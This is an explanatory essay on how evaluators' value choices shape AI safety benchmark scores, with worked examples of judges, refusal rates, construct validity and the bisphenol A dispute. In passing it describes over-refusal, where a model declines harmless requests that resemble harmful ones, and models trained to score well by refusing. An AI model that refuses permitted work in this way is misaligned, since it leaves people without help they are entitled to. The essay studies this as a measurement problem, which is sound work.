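# How evaluators' values shape AI safety benchmarks, and how to audit the benchmarks for bias

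## What safety benchmarks measure and what postpositivists say about research

An AI safety benchmark is a fixed set of prompts or tasks with a scoring rule. Researchers run several AI models on it and compare the scores to see how the models behave where harm is possible, such as when a user asks for help with a crime. According to *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026), a study of the safety benchmark HarmBench, benchmark scores also shape the tests done before a model's release, the guidelines that buyers follow and the model cards in which developers describe their products, but hardly anyone audits what the scores measure.

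No instrument measures a model's safety directly, so people have to decide what counts as unsafe, whose judgement counts, how to recognise harm in a response and how to combine the results. Two teams could make these decisions differently, both in good faith, and publish different scores for the same model. Postpositivism, a position in the philosophy of science, is relevant to this kind of situation. Postpositivists hold that there are truths to find, but that researchers know them only imperfectly, partly because of their own values and assumptions. They conclude that researchers have to look for bias in their own work.

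### One prompt, from harm category to ranking

In an invented prompt, a user asks, "How do I open a locked filing cabinet without the key?" Nearly everyone who asks this has lost the key, but a few people want to read somebody else's papers.

Benchmark builders usually start from a list of harms and write or collect prompts for each one. Suppose they put a question about filing cabinets under "theft and burglary". Somebody has already decided to list theft but not, say, bad tax advice, and how many prompts theft should get. Somebody has also decided that the question counts as theft, perhaps after consulting raters, the people who label prompts or responses as safe or unsafe. The choice of raters matters too, since a locksmith and a recent burglary victim may read the question quite differently.

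Next, a model answers. The builders chose how to word the request, whether the model sees any other instructions, and whether the user can follow up. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), a survey of the field, found that 143 safety benchmarks, 68% of those it covered, rely on exchanges of one message and one reply. A real user might later mention that the cabinet belongs to a colleague who is on holiday, but such a test would end before then. Suppose the model replies that the manufacturer can often supply a new key from the number stamped on the lock, and that otherwise a locksmith can drill the lock out.

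Labeling thousands of replies by hand is slow, so most of the work is done by a judge, a model or rule that automatically decides whether a reply is harmful. A very simple judge searches for stock phrases of refusal and counts every reply without one as harmful, including the cabinet reply. A more elaborate judge is a second language model with written instructions, and its labels depend heavily on them. The cabinet reply is arguably harmful if the instructions count any help to a thief, because drilling does open the cabinet, but not if they count only help that a thief couldn't get from a minute's thought. The benchmark's builders chose the instructions, and if they compared the judge with human raters, they also chose the raters and decided how much disagreement to accept.

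Evaluators then use the labels to calculate the harmful-response rate, *H*/*N*, where *N* is the number of prompts and *H* is the number that draw a response the judge labels harmful. When the prompts are adversarial, meaning designed to get round a model's safeguards, researchers call this the attack success rate. The refusal rate is the share of prompts that the model declines to answer. The two rates need not add up to 100%, because a model can answer a prompt but give a reply too vague or too wrong to help anybody. If Model A refuses 150 of 200 prompts, responds harmfully to 30 and vaguely to the other 20, its refusal rate is 75% and its harmful-response rate is 15%.

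Finally, the benchmark ranks the models by these rates. Suppose Model B gives 24 harmful responses to the same 200 prompts, a rate of 12%, and so ranks as safer than Model A. Suppose also that 10 of A's harmful labels, but only 2 of B's, went to replies like the one about the cabinet. If the builders rewrite the judge's instructions to count such replies as harmless, A drops to 20 out of 200, or 10%, and B to 22, or 11%. A now ranks as safer, though neither model's answers have changed. These made-up figures show that changing one line of a judge's instructions can change a ranking, but they are not evidence of how often this happens in real rankings.

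A model can also get a harmful-response rate of zero by refusing every request, which would make it useless. Researchers therefore test for over-refusal, which is refusing a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. This test needs a second set of prompts that only look dangerous. The filing cabinet question would fit in that set, where refusing it would count against the model, even though the same refusal counted in the model's favour under "theft and burglary".

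### What the number is supposed to stand for

Specialists in measurement use "construct" to mean the attribute that a test's builders want to measure, and "construct validity" to mean the degree to which the score reflects it.

"Safety" is a very broad construct, and *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* argues for starting with harmful refusal, a narrower construct defined as a model's tendency to decline harmful requests. For a single dataset, one can then ask whether this tendency exists and whether it alone drives the responses. The requirement that the construct exist comes from the psychometrician Denny Borsboom. It matters because a model might decline the cabinet question because it tends to decline harmful requests, or because it tends to decline anything containing the word "locked", and the score would be identical. And if a model's refusals about theft were unrelated to its refusals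 about weapons, an average over both would not measure any one tendency. Such an average might still be good enough for some purposes, and the study grants that a score built from a mixture of problem behaviours can rank models by overall safety.

Validity is different from reliability, which is the degree to which a test gives the same result again when nothing relevant has changed. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in the evaluation of language models, treats reliability as necessary but insufficient, because a benchmark can reproduce the same score while systematically missing part of its construct. For example, the judge that searches for refusal phrases will label the cabinet reply harmful every time. Anyone who thinks the reply is harmless will consider that label a mistake, but running the benchmark again won't expose it. Bias tends to be consistent in this way, so repetition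 is a weak defence against it.

*Measurement Without Validity* (2026) draws on psychological testing to set out what would count as evidence that a benchmark is valid. Content validity depends on whether the 200 prompts cover the harms in question or only the ones that were easy to write prompts for. Criterion validity depends on whether scores match an outside measure, such as whether models with high harmful-response rates go on to do more harm in actual use. A refusal score should also correlate with other measures of refusal (convergent evidence) and not with measures of something unrelated, such as skill at algebra (discriminant evidence).

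*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applied this last idea to 56 AI benchmarks. Because any single benchmark used for comparison may itself be invalid, the study compared whole groups of benchmarks that supposedly measure the same thing, such as bias or reasoning. One benchmark that didn't fit its group was BBQ, a set of questions about people from different social groups, designed to test for social bias. Models' rankings by accuracy on BBQ resembled their rankings on reasoning benchmarks more than their rankings on other bias benchmarks. The study cautiously concludes that BBQ accuracy may measure reasoning. The correlation doesn't settle this, because models that reason better might also be less biased. Still, a buyer would have weak grounds for treating BBQ accuracy as a straightforward measure of fairness.

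Safety seems to be an especially hard construct to define. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* describes a "proxy-of-a-proxy", in which builders turn an abstract idea of safety into prompts and then reduce the prompts to outputs and scores. Only 79 of the benchmarks surveyed (38%) explicitly base their definitions or proxies on an established framework, a regulation or a societal standard. The builders of the others may have had good reasons that they never wrote down, but readers have to trust the definition or reconstruct it from the prompts. The survey also points out that many of the harms in question exist only in relation to competing values and interests. For example, the owner of a filing cabinet may disagree with an employer or a spouse about who may open it.

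Some flaws in benchmarks may have nothing to do with evaluators' values. *EvalSafetyGap* reports a review by Bean and colleagues in which 27% of AI benchmarks relied at least partly on convenience sampling (using whatever material is easy to get), and only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Such shortcuts can result from ordinary haste, so an audit has to distinguish haste from the influence of values.

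### Positivists, postpositivists and constructivists

The suspicion that researchers find what they value is much older than AI. In *The Value-Oriented Bias of Social Inquiry*, the philosopher of science Ernest Nagel described the charge that social scientists' social values influence their findings and even control how they assess the evidence. Several schools of thought have formed around this charge. In *Competing Paradigms in Qualitative Research*, Guba and Lincoln (1994) sort them by their answers to a few basic questions, including what there is to know, how the researcher relates to it, and what role values play. Three of these schools matter for benchmarks.

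| | Truth | The researcher | Values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positivism | One real world, which researchers can come to know as it is | A detached observer who neither affects the object nor feels its effects | Good procedure keeps them out |
| Postpositivism | One real world, which researchers can know only imperfectly and with some probability | Never fully detached; objectivity remains the aim, and critics and peers help to guard it | Unwanted but unavoidable as a source of bias, so researchers must search for their effects |
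| Constructivism | Many realities, which people build out of social life and experience | A participant, whose exchange with the people under study creates the findings | Part of what forms the findings, and researchers should not try to shut them out |

A positivist would take Model A's 15% as a measurement of the model's actual harmful-response rate, provided the test was run properly. A postpositivist would agree that there are facts about how the model behaves, but would treat 15% as an estimate that the builders' outlook may have pushed up or down. They would then test the estimate with other prompts, other raters and other judges to see if it holds up. Guba and Lincoln call this strategy "critical multiplism", the use of several methods to try to falsify a hypothesis. A constructivist would start from the word "harmful", and would bring the locksmith, the burglary victim and the builders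 together to compare what they mean by it, in the hope of reaching a better-informed consensus. They would see the 15% as based on one group's understanding of harm, and would want to know which group's it was.

People tend to caricature all of these positions. Shadish (1995), in *Philosophy of Science and the Quantitative-Qualitative Debates*, points out that most social constructivists mean that people construct *knowledge* of reality, and do not doubt that reality exists. Guba and Lincoln, also constructivists, go further and write of multiple realities. Shadish objects equally to loose use of the word "positivist". Logical positivism, the programme of the Vienna Circle in the early twentieth century, tied knowledge to direct experience and to a rigorous formal language. Philosophers gave it up decades ago, and the label survives mostly as an insult. *Social Science and Its Critics* describes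 positivistic social science after the Second World War more mildly, with ideals that included laws and predictions, quantitative methods and the avoidance of values, and it also objects to caricature. So it is probably best to think of positivism here as an attitude that anyone can slip into, for instance by copying a harmful-response rate into a procurement document without asking who decided what was harmful.

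### What the postpositivist claim commits one to

Part of the postpositivist case is about evidence in general, not values. Taber (2016) writes in *Educational Research Methods* that no finite number of examples can prove a general conclusion, so researchers can support a hypothesis but never prove it. They cannot absolutely disprove one either, since a defender can always blame a bad result on human error, a technical failure or a flaw in the theory behind the instrument. Likewise, a model that gives no harmful response to 200 benchmark prompts may give one to the next, and a developer whose model scores badly can blame the judge, sometimes rightly. Taber adds that scientists' preference for simple explanations is a form of bias.

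According to Katherine Miller's textbook *Communication Theories*, researchers' values and beliefs may influence their choice of measures, populations, questions and definitions, and how they analyze and interpret the results. Each of these has a counterpart in the story of the filing cabinet. The judge and the rate are measures. The raters are a population and, in a looser sense, so are the prompts. The list of harms determines the questions, and somebody's idea of "harmful" supplies the definition. Describing 10% and 11% as "safer" and "less safe" is an interpretation.

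Postpositivists regard the resulting bias as unwanted but unavoidable, and they hold that researchers must try to detect and correct it. Pretorius (2024), in *Demystifying Research Paradigms*, likewise stresses that researchers must account for how their own biases and values influence their work. Values can enter at any of Miller's points, but they may not enter at every one, and they may have little effect where they do. "Unavoidable" has to apply to research as a whole, because asking researchers to correct bias would make no sense if no particular bias could ever be removed.

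Guba and Lincoln disagree with Miller's account of postpositivists. They group postpositivists with positivists and write that both exclude values and deny their influence. They state at the outset that they are committed to constructivism and invite readers to take this into account, which seems wise, because they also dismiss postpositivism in a footnote as a kind of "damage control". Still, their disagreement with Miller is smaller than it looks. They say that postpositivists see values as confounding variables, unwanted influences that distort a result, and keep objectivity as an ideal while admitting that they never quite reach it. A researcher who believed both of those things would have every reason to look for the influence of values, as for any other confounder. In Miller's account, postpositivists also admit that some of that influence will always remain.

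The word "postpositivism" also has more than one meaning. Shadish notes that philosophers have used it for many different successors to logical positivism, and some policy scholars use it for a view much closer to the constructivist row of the table. In *Beyond Empiricism*, for example, Fischer (1998) rejects the positivist rule that researchers must keep facts and values strictly apart. Fischer argues that what people take to be a fact is in effect the decision of a community of inquirers with shared presuppositions, and that other groups, reasoning in other ways, can make valid judgements about the same thing. Fischer would keep empirical methods but set them inside a wider argument about what matters. When a safety score is disputed, Fischer's view calls mainly for a debate about presuppositions, while on Miller's view the score may also be simply inaccurate, and somebody should be able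 to measure the error.

That possibility is what makes the milder version testable on benchmarks. Suppose a benchmark's own documentation defines harm as practical help that a thief would otherwise lack, and the judge keeps flagging the advice to call a locksmith. That is an error, a departure from what the builders said they were measuring, and evidence can reveal it. Whether advice about locked cabinets ought to count as harmful in the first place is a value choice, which evidence alone cannot settle because it depends on what people think matters. (Philosophers also disagree about when values have a legitimate place in research, so a value choice is not automatically a bias.)

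We can't tell from the philosophy how much these choices change the safety results that researchers and developers report. Where they do change the results, can the procedures that other fields use to detect bias detect the change?

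## When a researcher's values count as bias

Every safety benchmark contains value choices, starting with its list of harms. If all of them counted as bias, every benchmark would be biased, and a buyer couldn't use the label to choose between benchmarks. So an auditor needs a way to distinguish values that distort a result from values that research requires. Philosophers of science have argued about this distinction for decades, mostly in relation to drugs, chemicals and intelligence tests, and they still disagree.

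### The value-free ideal and inductive risk

Traditionally, whether a researcher's values count as bias depends on which stage of research they influence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity* distinguishes four stages: choosing a problem, gathering evidence, accepting or rejecting a hypothesis, and applying the result. Hardly anyone objects to moral or political values in the first or last stage. Under the *value-free ideal*, scientists should minimize the influence of such values on the two middle stages. They may still prefer accurate, simple or consistent theories, because these "epistemic" values plausibly point towards the truth. On this view, a benchmark's builders may write 200 prompts about burglary because they care about it, but how much they care shouldn't affect how many replies they count as harmful.

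In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists can't live up to the ideal of assessing hypotheses without making ethical judgements. Accepting and rejecting hypotheses is part of their job. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so they have to decide when it is strong enough, and how strong it should be depends on how bad a mistake would be. If scientists wrongly accept that a drug is safe, some patients die of its side effects, and if they wrongly reject that claim, others die for lack of treatment. Weighing those deaths against each other is an ethical judgement. Philosophers call the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis *inductive risk*.

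Two replies came within a few years. Richard Jeffrey proposed that scientists report only how probable a hypothesis is, and leave the decision to accept it to whoever has to act on it. Isaac Levi pointed out that scientists commit themselves to the standards of their profession, such as a 5% cut-off for statistical significance, so their individual ethics need not affect what they accept. Douglas, in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, argues that reporting uncertainty doesn't remove the problem. A probability is an estimate that may be wrong, so somebody still has to judge whether it is good enough. That value judgement comes earlier, where it is harder to see. Levi's reply has a similar weakness, since a profession also has to weigh the consequences of mistakes when it settles on 5%. But his approach takes the decision away from the person with a stake in a particular result, which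 seems worthwhile.

Douglas also shows that inductive risk arises long before anyone accepts a hypothesis. In a study completed in 1978, researchers gave rats one of three doses of dioxin, a toxic pollutant, or none. After two years they killed the rats and checked slides of their livers for tumours. Over the next fourteen years, three groups re-examined the same slides and reached different conclusions about how much liver cancer the rats had. A pathologist judging a doubtful slide risks burdening industry needlessly by calling it cancerous, or leaving people exposed by calling it clean. According to Douglas, officials in Maine used an industry-sponsored re-reading to weaken the state's water-quality standards. A rater faces much the same choice with a doubtful reply about a filing cabinet, and so does whoever sets the score above which a judge calls a reply harmful.

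In Douglas's view, however, values may help scientists decide how much evidence is enough but must not replace evidence. A pathologist may demand more evidence before calling a slide clean because a missed cancer would be worse than a false alarm, but must not call it clean to please the client.

### A defence of the ideal

Sikorski (2024), in *Values, Bias and Replicability*, thinks that Douglas's rule still allows values too much influence. Suppose two scientists test whether a medical product has harmful side effects, and both get the same inconclusive data. One grew up in a town with high unemployment, thinks of the jobs the product would bring, and wants a lot of evidence before calling it dangerous. The other has a family history of serious disease and wants much less. They reach opposite conclusions, and neither has broken Douglas's rule. Yet readers wanted to know about the product,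 and the scientists' personal histories determined the conclusions.

Sikorski connects this with the replication crisis, the discovery that many published results don't hold up when the study is repeated. In one large test, researchers repeated 100 psychology experiments from prestigious journals, and fewer than half of the attempts succeeded. If scientists with different values choose different methods, some of their results will conflict for that reason alone, although Sikorski doesn't claim that this is the main cause of the crisis. Even a noble value can steer a study towards a false result. Researchers should still try to be value-free even though nobody can be entirely so, just as we want jurors to try to be impartial even though there has probably never been a perfectly impartial jury.

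Sikorski suggests that scientists can get closer to the ideal by hedging their conclusions, and that a field can do so by agreeing on conventions for the choices that evidence leaves open. Both scientists in the example could have written that the data were inconclusive, then shown what follows under a strict standard and under a lenient one. Hedging still involves some value judgement, as Douglas would point out, but a small judgement about an error estimate will usually do less damage than a hidden one about whether the product is dangerous.

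In *Objectivity, Value-Free Science, and Inductive Risk*, Hoyningen-Huene (2023) goes further and denies that inductive risk threatens objectivity, because the value judgements involved don't lower science's existing standards. This is persuasive where a field has a minimum standard of evidence that values can only raise, but less so where neither choice is more cautious than the other. For example, a pathologist who demands more evidence before diagnosing cancer will raise fewer false alarms but miss more cancers.

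### Bisphenol A

Sikorski's main real-world example is the dispute over bisphenol A, a chemical that manufacturers use to make polycarbonate plastic and food can linings. It acts as a weak estrogen in the body. Toxicologists disagree about whether doses close to those people get from food can harm animals, especially before birth. The record is more complicated than the story of plain corruption that people often tell.

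The link between funding and results is striking. Vom Saal and Hughes (2005), in *An Extensive New Literature Concerning Low-Dose Effects of Bisphenol A*, counted 115 animal studies of low doses published by the end of 2004. Of the 104 government-funded studies, 94 (90%) reported significant effects, while none of the 11 industry-funded studies did. If the 21 negative results had been distributed at random among the 115 studies, the chance of all 11 industry studies being negative would have been about one in two billion. Luck doesn't explain the link, but a difference in how the two groups designed their studies might.

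Sikorski's retelling of these figures says that the industry studies found no *carcinogenic* effect, but the count covered significant effects of any kind. In *Bisphenol A*, a reply to a critic, vom Saal and Hughes (2006) wrote that government agencies had funded 100% of the studies that showed effects. That is a share of the positive studies, not of the government-funded ones, so it is compatible with the 90%, but a hasty reader could easily take it to mean that every government-funded study found harm. The researchers who did the count were also parties to the dispute, since vom Saal's laboratory had published some of the best-known low-dose findings. On the other side, the American Plastics Council paid for a review from the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis, which covered 19 studies and called the evidence for low-dose effects "very weak".

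A study can miss a real effect without anyone faking anything, for example by using the wrong kind of rat. If a chemical acts as an estrogen, and a researcher gives it to rats that barely respond to estrogens, the treated rats will look like the untreated ones. The researcher will truthfully report no difference, just as they would if the chemical were harmless.

Rat strains do differ in this way. Colborn's *Setting Aside Tradition When Dealing with Endocrine Disruptors* describes an experiment in which bisphenol A affected the vaginal lining of F344 rats at 37.5 mg per kilogram of body weight. It had no such effect on Sprague-Dawley rats, another common laboratory strain, even at 150 mg per kilogram, although both strains cleared the chemical equally well. Both doses are far higher than what people take in from food, so although the experiment shows that the strains differ in sensitivity,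 it doesn't show that low doses are dangerous.

A positive control would reveal the problem. The researcher gives a further group of animals a substance already known to have the effect. If these animals respond, a negative result for bisphenol A means something. If they don't, the experiment couldn't have detected the effect in the first place. (Whether benchmarks can have positive controls is a question for later.)

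Myers, vom Saal and colleagues (2009) report in *Why Public Health Agencies Cannot Depend on Good Laboratory Practices* that the Sprague-Dawley rats in a large industry-funded study need at least 50 µg per kilogram a day of ethinylestradiol, the estrogen in contraceptive pills, to show the kinds of effect the study was looking for. They put a woman's daily dose from the pill at about 0.3 µg per kilogram, and Colborn puts it at 0.5, so the rats need 100 to 170 times as much. Myers and colleagues also estimate that bisphenol A is typically about 1,000 times weaker than such estrogens when it acts through the classical estrogen receptors. On those figures, the rats would need something like 50 mg of bisphenol A per kilogram a day, a thousand times the 50 µg that regulators then considered safe.

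The director of that study disagrees with nearly all of this. Tyl (2009), in *Basic Exploratory Research versus Guideline-Compliant Studies Used for Hazard Evaluation*, explains that official test guidelines don't require a positive control, because regulators have already checked that the measurements pick up real harm. Rats from the same supplier had responded to estrogen in another study, but at 180 to 200 µg per kilogram a day, which is weak evidence that they are sensitive enough. Tyl's other points are stronger. A rat study funded by Japan's health ministry also found no effects, so a negative result doesn't require industry money, though that study has the same weakness if its rats were equally insensitive. The study that first reported enlarged prostates in mice had only six or seven males per group, and two larger studies failed to reproduce the result. When animals swallow bisphenol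 A, the gut and liver inactivate more than 95% of it before it reaches the general circulation, so there is reason to doubt experiments that inject it.

The use of rats can't be the whole explanation, because those two larger studies, both industry-funded, used mice. Their positive control, the estrogenic drug diethylstilbestrol, also had no effect. According to Myers and colleagues, a US government panel therefore rejected both studies as unusable. Tyl replies that vom Saal had recommended the dose, and that nobody has replicated the drug's supposed effect at that dose. A failed positive control shows that an experiment is insensitive only if the drug does have an effect at the dose used, and the two sides didn't agree that it did.

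*Critical Evaluation of Key Evidence on the Human Health Hazards of Exposure to Bisphenol A* (Hengstler et al., 2011) calls it "naive" to explain the gap between industry and university results by money. It gives a more mundane explanation, which is that university researchers look for new mechanisms, usually with few animals, whereas companies mostly fund standard studies because regulators demand them. This is a fair point about motives, but it doesn't show whether the standard studies could have detected the effect.

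Regulators have had to choose among these studies, and their conclusions have varied enormously. *Controversy on Health-Based Guidance Values for Bisphenol A* (Leist, Buettner and colleagues, 2024) compares the daily intakes that European authorities have judged safe.

| Year | Authority | Tolerable daily intake, µg per kg of body weight | Effect behind the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | European Food Safety Authority | 50 | Lower organ weights in rodents |
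| 2015 | European Food Safety Authority | 4 (provisional) | Kidney damage in mice |
| 2023 | German Federal Institute for Risk Assessment | 0.2 | Lower sperm counts in rats |
| 2023 | European Food Safety Authority | 0.0002 | More of one type of immune cell in mice |

The highest figure is 250,000 times the lowest, and a 2021 draft proposed a limit five times lower still. Leist and colleagues put an adult's intake from food at roughly 0.1 to 0.4 µg, based on data that are now old. That intake would be at most 1/125 of the 2006 limit but 500 to 2,000 times the latest European one. Leist and colleagues reject the study behind the latest limit because nobody has independently confirmed it, its raw data are unavailable, and it is unclear whether extra immune cells of this type harm the mice, let alone people.

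Even a single study can yield two limits. According to *Qualichem In Vivo*, a method for assessing the quality of animal studies, one European body concluded from Tyl's rat study that 5 mg per kilogram a day was the highest dose without harm. A year later, another body dismissed the weight changes at 50 mg in the same data as not "consistent" and chose 50 mg instead. Much the same happened with the dioxin slides. The two bodies may just have differed in how readily they would treat a doubtful change as harm, without either being careless or corrupt.

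### Anderson, Wilholt and Longino on where to draw the line

If values can legitimately affect a study, their presence alone doesn't make it biased. According to Sikorski, Elizabeth Anderson proposes that values may play a part in research unless they "drive inquiry to a predetermined conclusion". Anderson developed the idea through research on divorce. Researchers who see divorce only as harmful, and ask families only about harm, will find only harm. If they also ask about benefits, they may still find mostly harm, but the answers could have led them to a different conclusion.

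Applying Anderson's test to bisphenol A research means checking whether the rats could have shown an effect at the doses in question. If they couldn't, the researchers had fixed the result by choosing those rats, whatever they hoped to find. The test is very useful to auditors because they can rarely prove a motive but can often check whether a different result was possible.

Sikorski objects that Anderson's test misses researchers who want any positive result rather than a particular one. The psychologist Dorothy Bishop showed by simulation that researchers who look for a link between handedness and developmental disorders are almost certain to find one if they can choose their definition of handedness after seeing the data. But "there is a link" also seems to be a conclusion, and in Bishop's simulation it was almost predetermined. The test can probably handle this case if applied to the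 whole procedure, including the choices researchers make after seeing the data.

Torsten Wilholt puts more weight on the research community. In *Bias and Values in Scientific Research*, Wilholt accepts that nobody can fully separate science from outside influences, but argues that some research is still defective because of what somebody wanted it to show. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Wilholt defines this "preference bias" as breaking a research community's conventional standards to reach a particular result. On this view, conventions matter because they let scientists rely on each other's work without first asking about each other's values.

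The bisphenol A case is difficult because there were two sets of conventions. Tyl's study followed the official guidelines for safety testing. Myers and colleagues appeal to the standards of experimental biology, and to advice from the US National Toxicology Program in 2001 that researchers should choose animals for their response to positive controls, "not on convenience and familiarity". But the panel behind this advice had already criticised Tyl's study in 2000, so the study's choice of rats predates the advice. It would be hard to call the study biased on Wilholt's definition. It may still have been unable to detect the effects it was testing for, so following the conventions of the day doesn't guarantee a sound result. Safety benchmarks are newer than toxicology and have fewer settled conventions to break, so an auditor who relied on Wilholt's definition alone might find very little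 bias.

Longino, in *How Values Can Be Good for Science*, argues that researchers bridge the gap between data and hypotheses with background assumptions they often don't notice, and that social values enter through these assumptions. Since people are bad at spotting their own assumptions, Longino relies on criticism by others, and sets four conditions for a community whose criticism works: it has recognised places for criticism, its members change their views in response, they share public standards that critics can appeal to, and they give each other a fair hearing regardless of status. The bisphenol A dispute meets some of these conditions, since the same journal published both Myers and Tyl, and European limits did change. But Myers and colleagues complain that US regulators often keep leading experts on a chemical off their review panels because they believe that knowing a chemical well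 makes a scientist biased.

Longino also notes that this remedy fails for an assumption that everyone in a community shares, because nobody there will criticize it. The assumption may even look stronger for having survived the community's scrutiny. Colborn's account of toxicology contains a likely example. Toxicologists traditionally tested high doses and worked down to a level with no effect, while endocrinologists knew that hormones can have effects at low doses that they don't have at high ones. It took people from outside the field to challenge the habit. If the builders of most safety benchmarks share an assumption about what a careful answer looks like, comparing their benchmarks won't expose it.

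### "Safe" describes and evaluates at once

Part of the dispute over bisphenol A was about the word "adverse". In *Are EDCs Blurring Issues of Gender?*, an article on hormone-disrupting chemicals, Newbold, a researcher at a US government institute, complained about the time scientists spend arguing over whether low-dose effects exist. Newbold thought they plainly did, and that the open question was whether they were adverse. More experiments would help answer that by showing what happens to the animals later. But calling a change adverse also means judging it bad, and an experiment can't establish that on its own.

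Philosophers use the term *thick concepts* for concepts that both describe and evaluate, such as "dangerous" and "safe". Somebody who calls a technology dangerous is predicting what may happen and also disapproving of it. A safe model is unlikely to contribute to events that somebody has judged bad enough to matter.

In *Making Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li (2022) argue that value-neutral AI benchmarks are neither possible nor desirable. They compare AI benchmarks with IQ tests and use the idea of thick concepts, which evaluate as well as describe. Intelligence is one, because calling something intelligent also praises it. Their argument applies easily to safety, which is if anything more obviously evaluative.

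They find values in three kinds of decision. Builders can't test everything, so they have to choose tasks, and their choice depends on which abilities or harms they think matter. They also have to decide what evidence would show that the test is valid. IQ researchers, for example, point out that scores predict health, education and careers, which people care about. A safety benchmark's builders could check their scores against crimes, user complaints or lawsuits, and a model that does well by one of these measures may do badly by another. The third kind of decision concerns the test's effects on the world. If a school gives more resources to pupils with high IQ scores, those pupils may do better later, and the test will seem to have predicted their success. Similarly, if developers train models to do well on a benchmark that rewards refusal, people may gradually come to equate "safe" with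 refusing.

Builders can't avoid all this by making "safe" a technical term. Some intelligence researchers have tried something similar by defining intelligence as *g*, a statistical factor that accounts for the tendency of people who do well on one mental test to do well on others. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li reply that *g* doesn't settle which narrower abilities deserve a test, or why anyone should care about the result. A builder could likewise stipulate that "safe" means a harmful-response rate below 5% on 200 particular prompts. That definition would be clear, but a buyer who reads that a model is "safe" will take the word in its ordinary sense, and the builder wanted to use the word because of that sense.

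They consider neutrality undesirable because of inductive risk, meaning that values ought to affect how much evidence one demands when mistakes would seriously harm society. But they leave more room for neutrality than their conclusion suggests, because they hold that once a benchmark's builders have settled the tasks and the standards of validity, the builders should assess the results by epistemic values alone. A builder may therefore decide for moral reasons to test for burglary, but may not lower a model's rate for such reasons. They cite Holistic Evaluation of Language Models, a broad benchmark from 2022, as a good example because its builders presented their choice of tasks as a social choice and said what they had left out.

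The philosopher Anna Alexandrova has worked out in more detail how to measure thick concepts, mostly using the example of well-being. Alexandrova advises researchers to make the value assumptions in their measures explicit, check whether they are controversial, and, if so, consult the people the research concerns. *Democratising Measurement* (2022), which Alexandrova wrote with Mark Fabian, compares three ways to handle a thick concept. Researchers can turn it into a technical term, make the value judgement themselves, or make it together with the people it affects. Alexandrova and Fabian prefer the last, especially where a measure will guide public policy. They tried it with a British anti-poverty charity, working with its staff and with people who had lived in poverty to define "thriving". For a safety benchmark, this would mean consulting the locksmith and the burglary victim before writing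 the judge's instructions. It would be slow, and the two might never agree, but the benchmark's builders would at least know what the disagreement was about.

### Can a score be biased if there is no right answer?

A bathroom scale that reads two kilos too heavy is biased because the person standing on it has a true weight. If there is no true answer to whether advice on drilling a lock is harmful, it is hard to see how a safety score could be biased in this sense. Critics could say they dislike the score, but not that it is inaccurate. This objection is more serious than the complaint that all research involves values, because it calls into question whether a benchmark can be audited for bias at all.

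Travis LaCroix and Alexandra Sasha Luccioni (2022) make a similar point in *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics*. Metaethics is the study of what moral claims are about and whether any of them are true. A benchmark compares what a system does with a correct answer, but ethics has no agreed set of correct answers. Even if there are moral facts, people don't agree on how to find them, and if there are none, an answer can only be correct by somebody's values. LaCroix and Luccioni conclude that no benchmark can measure whether an AI system is ethical, and that researchers should talk about values instead, which would force them to say whose values they mean.

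A constructivist could go further and argue that the locksmith's and the victim's ideas of harm are both real for those who hold them, because people create what counts as harmful through their social lives, as Guba and Lincoln hold. On this view, an auditor who calls one person's labels mistaken is only taking the other's side rather than discovering an error.

Disagreement doesn't prove that there is no truth, and people agree about a good deal anyway. Hardly anybody thinks that a chatbot should give a stranger working instructions for a nerve agent. But this is of limited use to an auditor, who most needs help with the many benchmark prompts about which reasonable people differ.

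A better reply is that an audit can compare the score with the standard the builders have supplied, so it doesn't need a moral truth. Whether the judge applies their definition of harm is a factual question. If they write that their labels represent the views of British adults, an auditor can check by surveying British adults. LaCroix and Luccioni object to benchmarks for ethics as such, not to checking a system against stated values, so their argument doesn't rule out such an audit. Constructivists can accept these audits too. Guba and Lincoln's criteria for good research include fairness to the different views involved, so a report that misstated what the locksmith thinks would fail by their standards as well as by a positivist's.

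The objection is still partly right, because an auditor can't show by evidence alone that a benchmark's idea of harm is wrong. Critics may well have good arguments against it, and they should make them, but they should present them as moral arguments.

### Three verdicts for an audit

An auditor can therefore ask whether any choice in a benchmark conflicts with what its builders say they are measuring and, if it doesn't, whether they have told readers about it. The answers lead to one of three verdicts.

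The auditor calls a choice an *error* if it makes the score depart from the benchmark's stated aim, as when a judge flags the locksmith advice contrary to the builders' definition. A test that could have only one result is also an error, because its builders present it as a measurement. Anderson's test applies to this second kind of error, and would cover an animal study that claims to look for estrogenic effects in rats that can't show them. The auditor doesn't have to prove that anyone meant to mislead, and the builders can usually correct the error.

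The verdict is *disclosed value choice* if the decision is compatible with the stated aim, evidence can't settle it, and the builders have stated it clearly enough for a reader to see the alternative. For instance, they might write that they count any help to a thief as harmful, however obvious, because they would rather annoy people who have lost their keys than assist a burglar. Disclosure doesn't make the choice right, but a reader who disagrees can discount the score or use another benchmark. The European Food Safety Authority partly met this standard for bisphenol A. It published the protocol, the uncertainty analysis and the comments from its public consultation as annexes to its *Re-evaluation of the Risks to Public Health*, so critics could see what they were disputing.

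The verdict is *undisclosed value choice* if the builders made the same kind of decision but readers can't find it. The builders may have counted obvious advice as harmful without saying so, or without noticing that they had a choice. The auditor can't correct this, because there may be no correct version. But the auditor can work out what the choice was, publish it and, where possible, show how a different choice would change the scores. Longino's warning applies especially here, because builders are least likely to write down what everyone around them takes for granted.

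Which verdict applies depends on how much the builders have said, so they have an incentive to be vague. Builders who define harm precisely can be accused of error more easily than builders who write only that their benchmark measures "safety." An auditor shouldn't reward vagueness. If a definition is so vague that the judge could label the locksmith reply either way without violating it, the builders have made the value choice through the judge's instructions instead. Unless they have published those instructions, the choice is undisclosed.

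## Choosing what counts as unsafe

Turning even a one-sentence definition of safety into prompts takes many decisions, and most of them leave something out. *InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI models will help with information operations, which it defines as one state's coordinated efforts to influence public opinion in another. Many states run such operations, but the benchmark draws only on media outlets, websites and officials' accounts linked to Russia, China and Iran. Quelle and colleagues chose these three because they are authoritarian and their operations are well documented.

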